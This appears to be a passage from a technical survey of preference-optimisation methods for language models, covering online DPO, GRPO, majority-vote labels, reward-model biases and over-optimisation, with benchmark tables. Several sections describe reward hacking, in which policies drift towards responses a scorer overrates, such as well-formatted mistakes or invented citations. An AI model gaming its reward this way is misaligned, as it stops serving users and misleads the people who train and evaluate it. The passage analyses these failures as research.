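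Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from wrong responses. With fresh samples throughout training and a limit on the size of each update, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on right responses alone gave an average of 56.1, compared with 56.3 for GRPO. The model trained on right responses alone improved faster at first, but its output soon became less varied and the GRPO model overtook it.

### Why each round needs new samples

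DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns it, so the policy learns less and less from a fixed set of pairs. The policy may also start making mistakes that the set does not contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as optimising the loss on an irrelevant distribution, because the model no longer writes text like the training pairs.

Pang and colleagues checked whether the later rounds helped only because they added data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1 to 74.8, whereas a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0. The second round also replaced the reference model, so the new samples may not explain the whole difference.

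Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they updated the model that writes the responses to match the model being trained. Offline DPO never updates it, online DPO updates it after every training step, and semi-online DPO updates it less often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the same checker throughout. For DPO, they randomly picked one right and one wrong response from each group of responses.

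| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Training on fresh responses instead of offline ones added 3.5 to 5.2 points on Math500. The offline responses came from the same model before training, so the difference is due to their age, not another model's style. Updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating every step, and it allows many responses to be generated in parallel while training continues.

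The likelihood term did not help in the online and semi-online runs, where the chosen responses did not become much less likely anyway. Using every right-wrong pair in a group instead of one random pair also made no substantial difference.

The gap was larger on open-ended requests, where a reward model scored the responses and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scored ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4% for offline DPO, 61.1% for DPO with an update every ten steps and 62.8% for online DPO. Updating only every 100 steps was unstable in this setting.

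### Online DPO and reinforcement learning

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, but results differed in other studies that used answer checkers. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same collection and got average scores of 48.8 with iterative DPO, 52.5 with PPO and 56.3 with GRPO. Their DPO run used separate code by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), so the loss was not the only difference.

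Rao and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Across group sizes from 2 to 16, the best average on five mathematics tests was 40.6 for iterative DPO and 34.8 for GRPO. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning is more fragile in small models, which may explain part of this gap. Its developers trained a small model with DPO on fixed pairs, then used reinforcement learning with a checker because a fixed dataset limits what DPO can teach.

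Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison is probably the fairest of the three, because they ran both methods in one system and sampled new responses at every step for both. It suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from training on newly sampled responses, though they tested only one model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A mathematics checker checks only the final answer, so it also passes a solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake or a guess. Pang and colleagues note that random guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, although their method still improved ARC scores. Lanchantin and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because the answers can be guessed, and proofs because they are hard to check by matching answers.

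Rao and colleagues had human experts and AI judges re-examine responses that a checker had passed. They sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing response. The table shows the share of passing responses that each evaluator judged wrong.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
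| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

If the human experts are right, up to half of the chosen responses on hard problems are faulty, and an AI judge would miss most of the faults. Bayes' theorem explains why the rate rises with difficulty. If the model really solves a problem with probability a, and the checker passes a wrong solution with probability e, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is

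(1 − a)e / ( a + (1 − a)e )

If an attempt that fails to solve the problem still has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, lucky guesses make up 5% of the responses marked correct when the model solves half of its attempts, but 49% when it solves one in twenty. Drawing more samples brings harder problems into the training data, and their chosen responses are more likely to be lucky guesses.

It is less clear how much this harms the trained model. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 16 lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 21.7 to 20.7, but raised that of Qwen3-4B from 56.7 to 57.8. Rao and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the known answers with "0". With 16 samples, at least one response matched the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples. Yet after four rounds, the 16-sample model scored 19.1 and the two-sample model 12.7. Rao and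 colleagues attribute the two-sample model's lower score to a shortage of data, but the false answers removed only 12% of its pairs, so this explanation seems incomplete.

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the checker to find which part of a solution matters most. They sample several completions after each step and estimate how often they end in the right answer. If the success rate is 20% after the first step and 80% after the second, the second step is critical. The model then writes a right and a wrong continuation from that point. The shared opening has the same log-ratio in both responses and cancels in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on what follows. The method relies on final answers, so it can't detect a faulty argument that happens to reach the right one.

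### A majority vote in place of the checker

When the correct answers aren't known, a developer can sample many responses to a problem and treat the most common final answer as correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO with such labels in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They used the responses that agree with the vote as the chosen responses and the others as the rejected ones.

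They distinguish two ways in which the vote can be wrong. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that the most common answer among, say, 32 responses is not the one the model gives most often overall. Or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. More samples fix only the first problem. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and a right one that the model gives with probability ρ, the chance that m samples pick the model's less common answer is at most

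exp( −2m (ρ − ½)² )

If each response is correct with probability ρ = 0.6, a majority vote of 33 responses is wrong about 12% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 2% of the time. If ρ = 0.4, the error rates are about 88% and 98%, so a larger sample makes a wrong label more likely.

When the majority vote is wrong, no pair favours a right response. Suppose 14 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right one and 8 give other wrong ones. Of the 14 × 18 = 252 pairs, 140 mark a right response as rejected and 112 compare two wrong ones. These errors all favour the same wrong answer, so they don't cancel out over many pairs as random labelling errors partly do. DPO makes the wrong answer more common, which increases its share of the next vote. The reference model is the policy from the previous step, so the loss doesn't pull the model back towards its original answers.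 Once every response gives the same wrong answer, no more pairs can be formed and that answer stays.

This happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, on which its initial accuracy was 0.8%. The voted answers were almost always wrong, but agreement among the responses rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

The method worked much better when the model was already fairly good. The table shows average accuracy before and after training.

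| Model | AMC before | AMC after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.8 | 55.9 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.5 | 34.6 | 40.3 | 58.4 |

The models trained on the test problems, without the answers, so the scores don't show how well they would do on new problems. Most of the improvement came from problems the initial majority vote had already got right. Training made a single response about as reliable as the vote had been, though the models also solved some problems the vote had got wrong.

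These results come from a modified DPO loss that makes smaller updates when the vote is divided. On AMC, this change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 42.0 to 45.8. The smaller updates protect only against unrepresentative samples, because the loss can't distinguish a large majority for a wrong answer from one for the right answer. The method also stores the responses to a problem once they all agree, and trains the model on them again if a later vote differs. This raised Llama's MATH-500 score from 56.3 to 58.4, but it could also preserve an early wrong answer.

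Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best of three competitors in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, including two in which all four methods collapsed. The researchers did not train a model with a real checker for comparison, so the results don't show how much accuracy voting loses compared with a checker.

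## Where scores and human choices disagree

An AI judge's score differs from a person's choice between two responses in who judges and in format, since a score rates one response and a choice compares two. Most studies that replace one with the other change both the judge and the format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) separated these differences by having the same people rate and compare the same responses.

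### The same people, rating and comparing

Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotator then chose one as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. Ties were not allowed, though annotators could declare both responses invalid. Three to five people did each task. The researchers averaged the three most similar choices, then discarded the 10% of tasks in which even these three were far apart and the 22% in which the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

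Agreement between annotators on the direction and strength of preference (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after this filtering. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes the pairs on which people disagreed.

Ratings and comparisons mostly matched. The gap between two helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with preference strength, though annotators gave both in one sitting, which probably made them more consistent. They differed mainly in close cases. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. Pairs built from the ratings alone would omit these preferences.

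Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on each kind of label. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses.

| Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, order only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons, order only | 92.7 |
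| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators thought the chosen response was. With this weighting, comparisons did about as well as ratings, so the format matters little if the label records the size of the difference. Combining weighted comparisons with ratings added 0.7 points, or 1.1 after the researchers extrapolated the change in the model's parameters. Adding comparisons that recorded only the order did not improve on ratings alone.

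The choice between ratings and comparisons matters more for how a developer can use the finished reward model. The model trained on ratings scores responses on a fixed scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on comparisons gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the rating model for filtering data at an absolute threshold. Turning scores into KTO labels requires the same kind of threshold, although Wang and colleagues did not test KTO.

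### How often scorers agree with people

Changing who judges has a larger effect. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 rate responses to real users' prompts, turned the ratings into pairs, and asked three people to judge a sample. The people agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. People typically agree with one another 70% to 80% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as another person would.

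Reward models vary more in how often they agree with people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a collection of real human choices, where guessing would match 50%. ArmoRM, the scorer in many of the DPO experiments described earlier, matched 60.6%, GPT-4o matched 67.7%, and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model matched 77.3%. ArmoRM scores 90.4 on RewardBench, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of agreement with people.

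Human labels and scorer labels can have the same agreement rate and still affect training differently. People's errors are partly random, but a scorer that overrates a feature makes the same error on every pair where that feature appears.

### Length, style and model family

RM-Bench measures one such error by pairing correct and incorrect responses written in different styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, and the incorrect response has it in the hard condition. The table shows accuracies that Liu and colleagues report.

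| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (27B) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

In the hard condition, the first three models do at best slightly better than chance. If their scores are used to label the pairs, DPO will often train a policy towards well-formatted mistakes. The last row suggests that better training data can remove most of this bias, even in a small model.

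Length is the best-known bias of this kind, and it also affects DPO training on human labels. People somewhat prefer longer responses, and DPO amplifies that preference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which responses kept getting longer throughout DPO training while their quality stopped improving. In the paper's own experiments, length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for a 1-billion-parameter model than for larger ones. The paper suggests that models with less capacity rely more on simple features.

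The order of the responses also affects which one an AI judge chooses. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose the second response 5 percentage points more often than the first. An earlier study cited in their paper found position effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude.

A judge may also favour its own model family. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. On three sets of difficult pairs with human answers, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other. On three sets with GPT-4's answers, the Skywork model was ahead by 10.8 to 19.2 points. It had apparently learned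 both people's preferences and GPT-4's, and the latter helped only on the sets with GPT-4's answers. This evidence is indirect because the two models also differ in other ways.

The same problem can distort published rankings. GPT-4o came first in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, which GPT-4 labelled. *Cheems* (2025) compared how well benchmarks predicted the ability of 26 reward models to choose the best of 32 responses. Benchmarks labelled by GPT-4o made worse predictions than benchmarks of the same kind labelled by people.

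### Picking the best of many

A developer who builds pairs from many samples needs a scorer that can find the best response in a group, which is harder than choosing between two. Zhou and colleagues tested both. In their best-of-N test, a scorer succeeds only if it ranks the winner above all the other responses in a list, of which there are at least two. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Scorer | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
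|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| ArmoRM | 78.7 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 49.7 |

Some of the drop is expected because the scorer must get several comparisons right instead of one. A scorer that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would place the winner above two others 64% of the time and above three others 51% of the time. Best-of-N results still generally predicted better than pairwise results how useful a reward model was for selecting responses on other benchmarks.

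Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark, in which most items require a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from one policy on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the results, so the benchmark is a good way to choose a reward model for picking the best of several responses.

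The benchmark score was a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with DPO on pairs labelled by the reward models.

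Preferences that differ from person to person are even harder to test for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of personalised preferences, and the best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

### How selection collects errors

Choosing the highest-scoring response favors responses the scorer overrates as well as good ones. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. On average, half of the top score then comes from true quality and half from error, however many samples there are. With 100 samples, the top score averages 3.55, but that response's true quality averages 1.77.

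In this case, more samples still help. More samples can do harm if the scorer has a rare but serious fault. Suppose one response in a hundred has a feature, such as a confident but invented citation, that always gives it the top score although its true quality is −2.

| Samples | True quality of top response, ordinary errors only | Chance that a faulty response is in the group | True quality of top response, with the fault |
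|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 5% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 18% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −0.62 |

In over-optimisation, quality rises at first and then falls below its starting point, while the score keeps rising. Conversely, the lowest-scored response may be a good answer that the scorer badly underrates. That is another reason to pick the rejected response from only a few samples, as Xiao and colleagues recommend.

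Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar model, in which a policy picks among normally distributed rewards with the help of noisy comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The gain is limited by whichever is smaller, the distance the policy may move or the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

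Researchers tested how reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward, as scored by the large model, grew roughly in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. Over this 500-fold increase in M, √(log M) rises by only 40%. For the smallest model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either form extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns.

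### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model whose faults the policy could exploit during training. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, each with seven values of β. They measured how far each model had moved from the reference model and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

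With all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. In runs with a small β, which moved furthest, the best results often came after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none of it. A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted the win rates well:

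win rate ≈ d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence supports the hump but doesn't favor this particular formula. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same hump and tries to improve the trade-off by adapting the strength of the KL penalty during training.

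Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A developer therefore can't detect the decline from the usual training metrics and needs people or a separate judge to compare the model's new responses.

The explanation lies in what the loss leaves open. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model. Two labellers compare the first two and disagree. The DPO loss is then lowest when both of those responses have the same log-ratio. Each of these policies meets that condition:

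| Policy | First | Second | Third | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Third response never written | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Third response nearly always written | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the first two rewards are equal and there is no evidence about the third, RLHF's objective would favour the unchanged policy because of its KL penalty. The DPO loss is the same for all three policies, so the final policy depends on the starting point and the path of training. With real responses, the pairs cover a tiny part of what a model could write, and nearly every possible response is like the third, with no evidence about its reward.

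In ordinary RLHF, the policy learns to write responses that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the policy is itself the implicit reward model, so an error about unseen responses changes how often it writes them. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data and made both responses in the pair less likely.

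People provided these labels, so the decline doesn't depend on a faulty scorer. DPO on scored samples can suffer from both the scorer's errors and the gaps in the loss. Drawing fresh samples in each round reduces the second problem, because the policy then trains on what it currently writes, but the scorer's errors remain.

### Ensembles and length control

The usual way to reduce a scorer's errors is to average several scorers. In the example with ordinary errors, averaging four scorers with independent errors reduces the share of the top response's lead that comes from error from a half to a fifth. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* presents a system that goes beyond averaging and learns how to combine several AI judges that follow different instructions.

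Averaging scores can't remove an error that all the scorers share, and shared errors are likely. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

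Length control has similar limits because it removes only one of the features that training can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but the model still over-optimised and did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL divergences.

### Mixing human and AI labels

A more promising approach is to spend a small amount of human effort where the scorer is weak. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, begin by having GPT-4o label every pair, and then repeat four steps:

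1. Train a reward model on the labels.
2. Rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.
3. Reverse the labels it most strongly contradicts, and send people the next pairs in the ranking.
4. Train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels with which the old model agreed most.

People also check a few of the pairs that look easiest, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure GPT-4o has broadly understood the task. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with human labels for 6% of the pairs, the method raised accuracy at predicting the human labels from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, with human labels for 7% of the pairs, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

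They then used the final reward model to label the full datasets and trained a policy on each dataset with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting policies with the supervised fine-tuned model.

| Labels for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
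| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Adding human labels to selected pairs helped far more than adding the same number at random. But selection wasn't enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful AI labels, accuracy was still about 76% after five rounds. With no human labels, it also stayed near its starting level, so the reward model could not correct GPT-4o's errors on its own.

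The accuracies near 90% are surprisingly high. If two people agree on 72.6% of pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match one person's labels at most 84% of the time. The human labels in this test were probably much more consistent than people's raw choices usually are, so the method may save less effort with ordinary labels.

Liu and colleagues combined human and model labels on a much larger scale. Over eight rounds, people verified a small set of pairs, and language models labelled many more, using similar human-labelled pairs included in their instructions. The researchers found which pairs in the human set the reward model got wrong and drew new pairs like them. Reward models then filtered tens of millions of public pairs, leaving 26 million.

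In the first round, the parts were tested separately by their effect on the average score across reward-model benchmarks. Filtering pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. This is good evidence for using a small set of human labels to calibrate an AI judge.

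The guidance and tools people have when labelling matter at least as much as whether people do the labelling. In a second test, the reward model initially scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when people also had a description of what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code. Unaided human judgement therefore added 0.4 points, only slightly more than the 0.1 points gained from language models, and most of the benefit came from careful checking. Both tests measured reward models, so they don't show how much a policy trained with DPO would gain.

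### Human labels at an earlier stage

Scoring new samples with a reward model trained on human comparisons still depends on human labels, but at an earlier stage. Wang and colleagues used their data both directly and through a reward model. Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they trained some policies with DPO on the human comparisons and others by reinforcement learning, using their best reward model to score new responses.

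| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on human comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO with the reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

REINFORCE produced a far larger gain than DPO from much the same human effort. But the reward model was also trained on the ratings, and reinforcement learning used fresh samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of replacing human labels with scores. The REINFORCE model's responses were also 27% longer than the original model's, and a GPT-4 model judged both tests.

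Scoring samples can produce unlimited new labels, but they contain no new human judgement. If the policy starts to write responses unlike those people compared, developers may need to collect more human comparisons. Changing the base model can have the same effect. Malik and colleagues saw PPO fail with reward models from other base models, so they advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. This means training a new reward model on the original preference data.
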